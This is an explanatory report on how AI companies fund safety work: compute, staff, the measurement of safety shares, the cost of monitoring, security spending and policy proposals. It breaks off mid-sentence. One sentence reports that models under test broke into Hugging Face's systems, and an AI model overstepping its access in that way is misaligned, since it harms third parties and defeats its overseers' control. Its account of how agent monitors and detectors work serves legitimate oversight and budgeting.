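# Securing budgets for safety work inside AI companies

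## What a safety budget is and who competes for it

A safety budget is the computing power, staff, money and time that an AI company sets aside for reducing the harm its models can do. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train large AI models, sell access to them, and spend the income and their investors' money on training more capable ones. Safety work uses the same chips and engineers as their other work, so each company has to decide how to divide its resources. People outside the companies also push for a division that suits them.

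Safety work covers alignment research (getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend), testing, monitoring, and safeguards against misuse. Inside the company, it usually competes for budget with capability research, which aims to improve what models can do.

### Compute, staff, money and time

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing capacity. Companies usually measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one specialised chip, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. Safety researchers need compute to train small experimental models, test large ones and study what goes on inside them.

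Staff matters because the people who best understand a large model are mostly those who built it, and they work in capability teams. Asking for safety staff therefore often means asking to move another team's engineers. When Anthropic enlarged its safety effort in November 2026, it transferred technical employees from the teams that train and run its models, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). For some projects, people are a tighter limit than chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some of the research depends more on human expertise.

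Money pays for salaries, outside testers and equipment, so it overlaps with the other components of a safety budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, sorts AI companies' spending into compute for research and development ("R&D compute"), other compute, staffing and everything else. Most of what a safety team wants falls under compute or staffing. Money can sit unspent if it comes without a claim on chips or people, because both take time to get.

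A company can give safety work more time by starting a training run later, holding back a finished model from customers, or restricting what its own staff may do with the model until tests are complete. Rojas describes Anthropic doing all of these at once. A delay helps only if someone is free to use it, and it can set capability research back by less than its full length. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the postponement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected this to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

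### Why compute is the scarcest

Unlike most things a company needs, compute takes time to get even with enough cash, because data centres take years to build. In the interview transcribed as Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that nobody can order a gigawatt of compute and have it delivered the following week. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the hourly rent of one widely used Nvidia chip rose 60% in a year, and that cloud providers are demanding multiyear contracts with as much as 30% paid upfront.

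*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-supplied developers probably had access to less than half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other firms hold the rest for their own purposes, so a developer that wants more this quarter has to outbid them.

Rao says Anthropic can use the same chips to develop models, speed up its own staff's work, or serve customers. Engineers call the last of these inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A GPU-hour used for an alignment experiment can't also be used to serve customers or train a new model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the same competition in a video covered by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, saying that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research.

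Sources disagree about how freely hours of compute move between these uses. In a 2025 comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk, an anonymous reader objects that research and serving customers do not trade off so directly. According to the comment, each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy nearly all the time. Rao, who helps make these decisions at Anthropic, says the company can shift compute at fairly short notice. The two accounts may describe different spans of time. Neither leaves idle chips in reserve, so an extra hour for safety probably comes out of other research within a budget period, and can also come from customers when the company redraws its budgets.

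Developers also can't reassign some of the compute that runs their models. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines, and the developer may have no operational control over that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A safety share of total compute is therefore a different commitment from a safety share of R&D compute.

Epoch AI found that final training runs used a small fraction of R&D compute at all three companies it examined. The rest goes to experiments and other development work, and requests for safety compute normally compete with that work. When a request is granted, the person who loses compute is likely to be a researcher partway through an experiment, who will know exactly what they lost.

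Rao adds that Anthropic keeps a minimum for model development and will not go below it even when it struggles to serve customers. A minimum like that protects capability research from product teams, but it protects safety research only if the company counts that as model development too.

### Safety research, safeguards and security

Three kinds of spending often go under the one word "safety", and they behave differently in a budget.

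Safety research aims to find new methods or new facts about models. Anthropic's research teams include an interpretability team, which tries to understand how language models work internally, and a Frontier Red Team, which studies what the newest models could mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that such work usually takes less compute than training a large model. A company can also put this work off for a quarter without any customer noticing, which makes it easy to cut.

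Safeguards protect a model that is already in use. They include classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, and monitors that watch what AI agents do. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that a monitor screens every action of the agents on Anthropic's main internal platform before the action goes ahead. The cost of that screening grows with agent activity, while the size of a research grant does not. A company that doubles its use of agents roughly doubles its monitoring bill unless it finds a cheaper monitor or watches less closely.

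Security keeps models, code and systems from theft and intrusion. The main thing to guard is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions new computing systems Anthropic was setting up for this purpose. Security and safeguards depend on each other, because a thief with the weights can run the model without its classifiers. But they require different skills, and even perfect security would not make a badly aligned model behave well.

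Confusing the three leads to bad budget deals. A company can announce a large rise in "safety and security" spending that goes entirely to security measures and filters, and its alignment researchers may get nothing from it. The line between safety and capability research is also unclear, since a better way of finding a model's errors makes the model both safer and more useful. Soni reports that when compute served both purposes equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and for that reason called its figures conservative. Another company could count the same work as safety and publish a higher share, so a measured safety share means little without its counting rule.

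### The claimants and what they want

Product teams want models that are fast, cheap to run and released on time, and they want enough compute to serve every paying customer. OpenAI has told its investors that compute is "now a product constraint", in a memo quoted in Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. A safeguard hurts a product team directly when it slows answers or refuses harmless requests, and helps the team less visibly when it prevents a scandal.

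Capability researchers want chips for experiments and an early start on the next training run. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told taekim that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that the talks about dividing it are the most intense the company has. These researchers also compete with one another. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits, and that people close to the company said work unrelated to language models often got too little. OpenAI's chief research officer disputed this account and said that long-term research still took most of the compute. A safety team may find allies among researchers who feel crowded out by the flagship product.

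Security staff want fewer people to have access to model weights, separate systems for the most sensitive work, and time to put both in place. Researchers tend to feel that these measures slow them down. A security team can therefore join a safety team in asking for a delay but also compete with it for engineers.

The finance department wants to buy enough compute to serve customers without running up ruinous bills, a problem summarized in Observer's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar and Anthropic's Krishna Rao Are Racing For Compute* (2026). It dislikes open-ended requests and chips already under contract that earn nothing, but has no particular objection to safety work itself.

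Employees want resources for their own projects, and many also want to work for a company they can defend. They can leave, which gives them some power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice once candidates gave them that reason. He is describing his own company's appeal, but the mechanism is plausible wherever skilled researchers have several offers.

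Investors want growth that justifies the price they paid, so they usually oppose delay. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. One day's trading is thin evidence of what shareholders will put up with over a year.

Regulators want information, tests and sometimes a delay before release. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. California uses a threshold of compute and revenue to decide which firms must meet its transparency requirements, according to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes a White House framework that would let federal officials examine certain models for up to 30 days before wider release.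 Complying with such rules takes up safety staff's time, and can either add to their budget or use up what they already have.

Cloud and chip suppliers want long contracts, payment in advance and customers who stay solvent. They have little direct interest in whether a rented chip runs a safety test or a chatbot. Their terms still affect how developers divide resources between safety and other work, because a developer that owes fixed payments for years will be reluctant to delay work that brings in revenue.

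Government customers want capable models, secure systems and sometimes permission for uses that a company's policy forbids. The Information wrote in 2026 that contracting decisions had begun to influence which uses companies define as acceptable. Within the same government, a regulator may ask for more caution while a purchasing office asks for fewer restrictions.

Because these groups' interests differ, the form of a request determines who opposes it. If a safety team asks for a training run to start a month late, capability researchers lose a month, but product teams may gain because the chips can serve customers in the meantime. If the team asks instead to delay the release of a finished model by a month, product teams lose sales, while capability researchers can keep working, perhaps with the new model's help. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues,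 proposes a similar split in public policy. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. Product teams already want something close to the last of these.

### Some bargaining terms

A negotiator's fallback is whatever they get if the talks fail, and it sets the worst deal they should accept. For example, a safety team might be able to build a testing tool that would save the research department 15,000 GPU-hours, and might value its own effort at 5,000. Both sides gain if the department gives the team anything between those two amounts. If a university then offers the team other work that would leave it 6,000 GPU-hours better off, the team's minimum rises to 11,000. If the department can also get a similar tool elsewhere for 7,000, it will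 give no more than that, and the two sides can no longer make a deal because their fallbacks have improved.

It also matters who can block a decision. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone whose consent a decision needs. Some hold a formal veto, such as a safety lead whose signature a release requires. The safety lead can use that signature in a negotiation because the product team can't release without it. Others can block in practice, such as a supplier who delivers late or the only engineer who understands a system. Advisers can't block a decision, however senior they are, so a team that can only advise has to offer something or find an ally who can block.

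Safety teams also face a commitment problem, which economists call time inconsistency: a company can make a sincere promise that is no longer worth keeping later. Suppose a safety lead approves a release today in return for GPU-hours next quarter. Before the quarter begins, a rival releases a better model, and every chip becomes more valuable to the product team. Because the safety lead can't take back the approval, the company gains a lot and loses little by breaking its promise. This is a serious risk in a business where demand is so hard to forecast. Rao describes a "cone of uncertainty" covering the next year or two, and the danger of buying compute for one point in it and ending up at another. The safety lead would be in a stronger position if the GPU-hours arrived before the approval, or if the company would lose something it valued by breaking its promise.

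## Measuring what safety work receives now

A promise of more GPU-hours is hard to judge without knowing how many the safety team already gets, and companies publish little about that. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing contained no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. People inside a company can work out a baseline from its records, but outsiders must rely on a few public counts of compute, staff and publications.

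### Anthropic's week in July

The best public figure for compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026). In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. Infobae lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of what the company counted as safety work. Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

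To calculate a percentage like this, someone has to sort a week's research computing into safety and everything else. Most of the judgement goes into that sorting. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic counts work that served both purposes "equally" as capability work. That wording doesn't cover unequal cases, so a project that was mostly about safety but also made the model somewhat more capable may have been counted entirely as safety, which would raise safety's share.

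The 6% also leaves out the compute that runs safety classifiers. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), gives this as one of Anthropic's reasons for calling the estimate conservative. This is a fair point about the company's total effort, but classifiers mostly run while a model is serving customers, and that compute isn't part of R&D. An estimate that counts classifiers as safety work should also include the compute used to serve customers in the total.

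A week is also a short sample. Suppose a safety team uses 3% of R&D compute in eleven weeks of a quarter and 15% in the week when it tests a new model before release. Its average is 4%, but measuring a single week would give either 3% or 15%. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together.

A second figure, 12%, is safety's share of the compute Anthropic used for AI-driven R&D, meaning research that AI agents carry out themselves. The Indian Express, Business Today, Infobae and IT之家 all report it that way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* misreports it as the share of Anthropic's R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, comes closer, writing that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety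 monitoring", depending on the type of research. But those percentages are shares of R&D compute, not of all computing, and they cover more safety work than monitoring.

Read correctly, the two figures also put a limit on something Anthropic's critics might want to know. AI-driven R&D is a part of all R&D. If it used a fraction *a* of R&D compute, and safety's share of the remaining research was *s*, then

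0.06 = 0.12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*).

If *a* is a quarter, *s* is 4%. If *a* is a half, *s* is zero, and a higher *a* would make *s* negative. So AI-driven research used at most about half of R&D compute that week, allowing for rounding, and safety's share of that compute was higher than its share of the rest. This may be because safety experiments are easier to hand to agents, or because safety teams are more short-staffed and delegate more, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

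Anthropic's report also says that Claude led 26% of the company's R&D work in August. That figure covers AI-led work for any purpose and doesn't measure the share of chips that goes to safety.

### Share of which total?

Most R&D compute doesn't go to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI's researchers Denain and Wu (2026), estimated how much of it did at three companies. Before a final run, companies run experiments at smaller scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that nobody outside ever sees. Many readers will picture "six percent of R&D" as a small safety project beside one enormous training run, which leaves out this earlier work.

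Denain and Wu took R&D compute spending for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents the companies filed when they went public. They then estimated the cost of each final training run from the number of arithmetic operations it needed. They divided that number by the operations a chip actually performs in an hour to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by the hourly rent. For example, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on chips that can do about 10<sup>15</sup> a second but average a quarter of that takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which costs about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Neither the rent nor the chips' efficiency is public, so they repeated the calculation over a range of plausible values.

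Final training runs came to 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The error bars are wide. One family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's figure, and without it the share falls to about 12%. But even rough figures show how the choice of total can mislead. If a company with OpenAI's 2024 proportions gave its safety team 6% of R&D compute, it could truthfully report that share or say that the team had more than half as much compute as all final runs combined.

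Denain and Wu measured spending, and they warn that the split would be different if measured in computing operations. Final training runs keep chips busy, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Likewise, a safety team that held 6% of the GPU-hours but kept its chips half as busy as everyone else would perform about 3% of the operations.

A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute. It uses 50 for R&D and 40 to serve customers, and the other 10 lie idle. Of the R&D units, 5 go to final training runs and 3 to safety research. Safeguards such as classifiers use 4 of the units that serve customers.

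| Safety units | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research (3) | R&D (50) | 6% |
| Research (3) | R&D without final runs (45) | 6.7% |
| Research (3) | All compute (100) | 3% |
| Research and safeguards (7) | All compute (100) | 7% |
| Research and safeguards (7) | Compute in use (90) | 7.8% |
| Research and safeguards (7) | R&D (50) | 14% |

The last row is wrong because it counts safeguards in the numerator but leaves the customer compute they belong to out of the denominator. The other rows all correctly describe the same company. Its alignment researchers have three units in every row, so they have no more at 7% than at 3%.

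Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish audited figures for everything they use their chips for. Their sample disclosure gives 64% to capability research, 4% to other research, including safety, 19% to customers, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 7% to idle chips. Readers can use such figures to calculate the shares that interest them. In this example, research outside capabilities uses about 6% of R&D compute, and that research and the classifiers together use 8% of the whole fleet.

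Anthropic's safety share can be roughly converted into dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and that at least 66% of it went to training, research and internal use. If safety's July share had held throughout that period, safety work would have received about 4% of all compute, or some $360 million. This is probably a little high for the work Anthropic counted, since "internal use" may include things that aren't R&D. The July share also covers only a single week, so it is weak evidence about the first half of the year.

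Safety's share of R&D can also change while its resources stay the same. Suppose the invented company puts its ten idle units into capability experiments. R&D grows to 60 units and safety's share drops from 6% to 5%. If the company instead moves ten units from capability research to serving customers, the share rises to 7.5%. The effect can be large at real companies because they are growing so fast. By the estimate in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion in the first half. A safety team whose share had halved would still have ended up with about two and a half times as much compute. Whether that left it better off depends on how much its workload grew, so a baseline needs to include the amount of compute as well as the percentage.

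### Counting people

Compute is a poor measure of work that depends on expertise. A staff count should be better, but the companies don't publish one. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, estimated that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column published in Mint in March 2026. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up a little over 3%.

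Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. Its broad count could include people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It also included people who keep the systems secure, though a budget for alignment research wouldn't cover them.

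OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low, but declined to supply a better one. Anthropic said the count of 119 people attributed to it "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. This is plausible, since an engineer who spends half the week building evaluations may not mention safety in an online profile. But for the true share to reach 10%, Glass.ai would have had to miss about two-thirds of the safety staff, despite searching so broadly. The companies could settle the question by publishing staffing figures they probably already have.

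Here too, the percentage depends on the total used. The 11,000 presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of them worked in research and engineering, the 373 people would be nearly 7% of the technical staff. The 3% and Anthropic's 6% of compute don't show that safety researchers have twice their fair share of chips, because the first figure covers the workforce of four companies and the second covers a week of R&D at one of them.

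Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. The column treats it as a sign of thin investment that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. That may be right, but a staff count would not show that this one employee's work affects every conversation the model has.

### Counting publications

Published research is the easiest of these measures to obtain, because anyone can count it, but it is the least reliable guide to budgets. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. Finke then classified each item as safety or not, whichever was more likely, and fitted a trend for each company.

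Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke was surprised, and suggested that Anthropic's safety research might have held steady while its product and capability teams began to publish more. Finke also pointed out that blog posts and entries in a paper index are different things, and that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly do.

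Readers of the version cross-posted to a discussion forum raised more serious problems. One noticed that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment blog. Another pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. The same reader argued that public data can't answer the question at all, because the companies don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to be published within about six months, but the reader replied that they rarely are.

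Because of that secrecy, safety's share of a company's publications can differ greatly from its share of the research. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 10 of them about safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications but 10% of its research. If the next year it again publishes eight safety projects but 24 of the others, safety's share of publications falls to 25%, even though the mix of research hasn't changed. A publication count can still show that a company has a safety programme and what the programme studies, but not how the company divides its chips between safety and other work. A company that stops publishing safety work altogether should explain why.

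### Building a baseline from internal records

Someone inside the company can measure this much better, because the programs that assign jobs to chips normally log who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. They can add up the GPU-hours for each project over at least one full budget period, then label each project. It's best to agree on the labelling rule before anyone has seen the totals.

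Most of the arguments will be about projects that mix safety and capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for possible limits on capability research. They would rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work, because companies may reframe their projects to avoid the label. The same caution suits a safety baseline, since a company could appear to raise its safety share by renaming projects. But Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense for slowing AI progress but would hide the most labor-intensive projects in a safety budget.

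A simple way to deal with mixed work is to calculate safety's share twice, counting only purely safety projects the first time and adding mixed projects the second. If a research division used a million GPU-hours last quarter, with 50,000 on purely safety projects and 30,000 on mixed ones, safety's share was 5% by the first calculation and 8% by the second. If the company later announces that it has raised the share from 5% to 8%, the safety team can check whether safety work received more GPU-hours or the company only started counting mixed projects.

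The log records only what people used. If the safety team was granted 80,000 hours and used 50,000, more chips would not have helped it much, and it should find out what held it back, which is often a shortage of engineers. Full-time equivalents measure staffing better than job titles do. Ten engineers from other teams who each spend one day a week on evaluations add up to two full-time posts, which a search like Glass.ai's would probably miss. The baseline should also record money spent on outside testers and equipment, and how many days the testers had with each finished model before its release. Those days may be the team's scarcest resource, and none of the public percentages include them.

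### Questions to ask of a quoted percentage

- What is the total? It might be R&D compute, all compute, staff or spending. Even "all compute" can mean different things, because cloud partners also run the developers' models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. A total based on each company's own bills would include those machines for one and leave them out for the other.
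- What counts as safety? Ask about security, customer safeguards and the monitoring of the company's own agents by name, and about work that also improves the model.
- Is the unit GPU-hours, dollars or operations?
- Does the figure describe a plan or actual use? OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute was a plan, while Anthropic's 6% describes what its teams used.
- Which period does it cover, and who picked it? A week just before a release may look nothing like the rest of the quarter.
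- How big was the total, then and now? Without that, nobody can tell a larger safety effort from a smaller company.
- Who did the sorting, and could anyone else repeat it? Anthropic describes its measures as prototypes, IT之家 reports, and acknowledges that companies still lack a common method and independent verification. Until they have both, a company's figure is safer to compare with its own earlier figures than with a rival's, and only if it has kept the same counting rule.

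## Deciding how much to ask for

Once a safety team knows what it receives now, it can work out how much to request in two ways. It can list the work it needs to do, cost each task and add up the results. Or it can claim a share of the company's resources and divide that share among its projects. A costed list is easier to defend because a finance officer can check every line, but it goes out of date when the company grows or a new danger appears. A share keeps up with growth, but often nobody can give a good reason why it should be 10% rather than 5%.

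### Costing a monitoring system

In August 2026 OpenAI put a price on a large safety task, monitoring its own models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. The cost therefore depends on how many tokens the models produce and how often the detectors flag something.

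OpenAI requires this monitoring when a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluations. For Astra, a stronger model that it had not yet released, the requirement covers all inference with tools. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute and says it varies substantially between workloads.

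The 20% overhead is a share of the compute that the system watches, not of all compute. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* says AI companies devote 20% of their resources to alignment, but the article explains that the figure is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. The overhead as a share of all compute is 20% multiplied by the fraction of compute that the system watches. If that fraction is 30%, the overhead is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6% of the original total. If it is 10%, the overhead is 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not give the fraction, so outsiders can't calculate the company's overall overhead.

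The 20% also applies only to inference. Reinforcement learning uses inference when the model attempts tasks, but not when the training program then adjusts the model's weights. If the attempts took 60% of a run's compute, monitoring would add 12% to the run's total compute.

A spokesperson told The Register that the cost was part of internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web. That still leaves the question of who inside the company gives up the chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and monitors 30 of them. If it can get six more units, nobody loses anything except the finance department. If it can't, it has to shrink some other work:

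- The monitored teams can pay. Their work falls from 30 units to 25, because 25 units of work and 5 of monitoring fill the same chips.
- Everyone else can pay. The other 70 units fall to 64, and the monitored work carries on as before.
- Research can pay for all of it. If R&D uses half the company's compute, losing six units costs it 12% of what it had.

A request should say which of these it assumes, since a research director who reads "6%" and then loses 12% will feel misled.

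By November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A team that had asked in August for a fixed number of GPU-hours would have run short within three months, and would have done better to ask for a rate, such as 20 GPU-hours for every 100 it had to monitor.

### Adding up a request

A hypothetical research division will use a million GPU-hours next quarter, and 300,000 of them will be inference that needs monitoring. Its safety team might cost the quarter like this:

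| Task | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% of 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Tests of new models | 3 models at 4,000 each | 12,000 |
| Alignment experiments | 40 experiments at 1,500 each | 60,000 |
| Failed jobs and reruns | 15% of tests and experiments | 10,800 |
| Total | | 142,800 |

The monitoring estimate is the least certain. If its overhead is between 10% and 30%, the total will be between 112,800 and 172,800 hours. It's better to show that range at the start than to ask for another 30,000 hours halfway through the quarter.

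A list of GPU-hours can also leave out the most expensive item. When OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems in the summer of 2026, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its engineers isolated risky programs from the internet and from one another, removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, and reviewed paused workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. A significant number were still paused in mid-August. A costed request therefore needs a line for engineers' time and another for delayed research.

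The bigger weakness of a task list is that it includes only the tasks someone has thought of. Before that summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. It widened the coverage after models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and widened it again when tests suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Even a careful list drawn up in June would have missed most of August's costs. So a team that budgets from a task list should also ask for a reserve, or for the right to reopen the budget when a test result changes what it has to do.

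### Sizing security

Security teams often decide how much to ask for based on which attackers they have to keep out. Anthropic did this in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules that tie its models' capabilities to the safeguards they need. It estimated that meeting its "ASL-3" security standard, which was meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights, would take roughly 5–10% of its employees working in security or closely related areas. At a company of 3,000 people, that would be 150 to 300 employees.

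Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so a security team can cite the estimate as a precedent, but no one can enforce it. The estimate was also loose, since a company can interpret "closely related" broadly enough to include many engineers. Even so, 5% for security alone is high compared with Glass.ai's disputed count, which put safety and security staff together at little more than 3%.

A finance department may prefer to ask what security is worth. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published the standard model for this in 2002. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks at all. Spending an amount *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the net benefit is

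[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

The company should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb calculated this optimal amount for two families of functions *S*, in which each dollar buys less protection than the one before. In both families, it was never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*.

For example, suppose an attack has a 40% chance of success and *L* is $100 million, so the expected loss is $40 million. Suppose also that spending *z* million dollars on security divides the chance of success by 1 + 0.1*z*. The best amount to spend is then $10 million, which halves the chance to 20% and the expected loss to $20 million. Spending and expected loss then total $30 million, the lowest the company can reach. The model's ceiling here is $14.7 million, which is 37% of the original $40 million expected loss. The 37%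 is an upper limit, though people sometimes quote it as a target, and it is not a share of the technology budget.

The ceiling isn't a general law either, because Jan Willemson later constructed other functions with diminishing returns for which the best amount is more than 37%. Gordon and Loeb also did not intend the model for catastrophic losses. In the model, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million, which makes no sense for a company that the larger loss would bankrupt.

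The formula also counts only the losses that fall on the company. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on other people. Raising *L* tenfold in the example to include that harm increases the best amount from $10 million to about $53 million. A company that ignores harm to outsiders could follow the formula correctly and still stop at $10 million.

Finally, the inputs to the Gordon–Loeb model are hardest to estimate for the most serious losses. Companies have long records of ordinary fraud and ransomware, but no record of state spies stealing the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Gordon–Loeb model is useful for arguing about routine losses. For the weights, it makes more sense to decide which attackers the company must keep out and then work out what the necessary measures would cost, as Anthropic did.

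### Claiming a share

The best-known proposal for safety's share of the budget came from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who argued in 2023, and again in *Science* in 2024, that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use (recounted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In July 2026, Anthropic's safety work received 6% of its R&D compute, less than a fifth of that share. The comparison is rough, because a budget also includes salaries and "ethical use" is broader than the work Anthropic counted, but the gap is too large for definitions to explain all of it. The one-third figure was a statement of priorities and wasn't based on a list of tasks, so a safety team can't use it to decide how to spend the money.

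*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the government could require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so safety would get at least 83% of the compute that doesn't serve customers. The earlier one-third proposal applies only to R&D compute. At a company that uses half its compute for R&D, it would give safety about 17% of all compute, compared with at least 25% under the newer proposal.

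The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects are a mixture. It would therefore make companies publish the code and results of whatever they do with the safety compute. A company that used those chips to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, researchers may then avoid running experiments on the company's best models and methods, because publication would leak them, and the safety work would be less relevant as a result. For these reasons, the group would allow some exceptions and start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Once the rules worked, the minimum could rise to something like 25%. In the meantime, the group recommends pilots at 5–20%.

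A safety lead should be careful about quoting, inside a company, the AI Futures Project's minimum of 25% of compute for safety. The project chose its minimums mainly to slow down capability research, and the safety minimum also gives companies something useful to do with the chips. The project doesn't claim that today's safety teams could make good use of a quarter of all compute.

The AI Futures Project also criticises its own proposal, because holding capability research to a constant share gains most of the extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when time is least valuable. The Institute for Progress (IFP) plan has no standing share and would move resources only after automated AI research had passed a set risk threshold.

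### A model of who should give up the compute

If safety gets more chips, either customers or capability researchers get fewer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to work out which group should give them up.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single company through what Gan calls the takeoff period. The period begins with the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With no regulation, the period lasts 18 months and the company's compute doubles every six months. The company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

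The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share of compute slows the research by about 29%. Because the company keeps adding chips, this cut would delay the end of the takeoff period by only 4.1 months.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just from studying the models it already runs. The other half follows a square root too. If safety's share is *s*, knowledge builds up at

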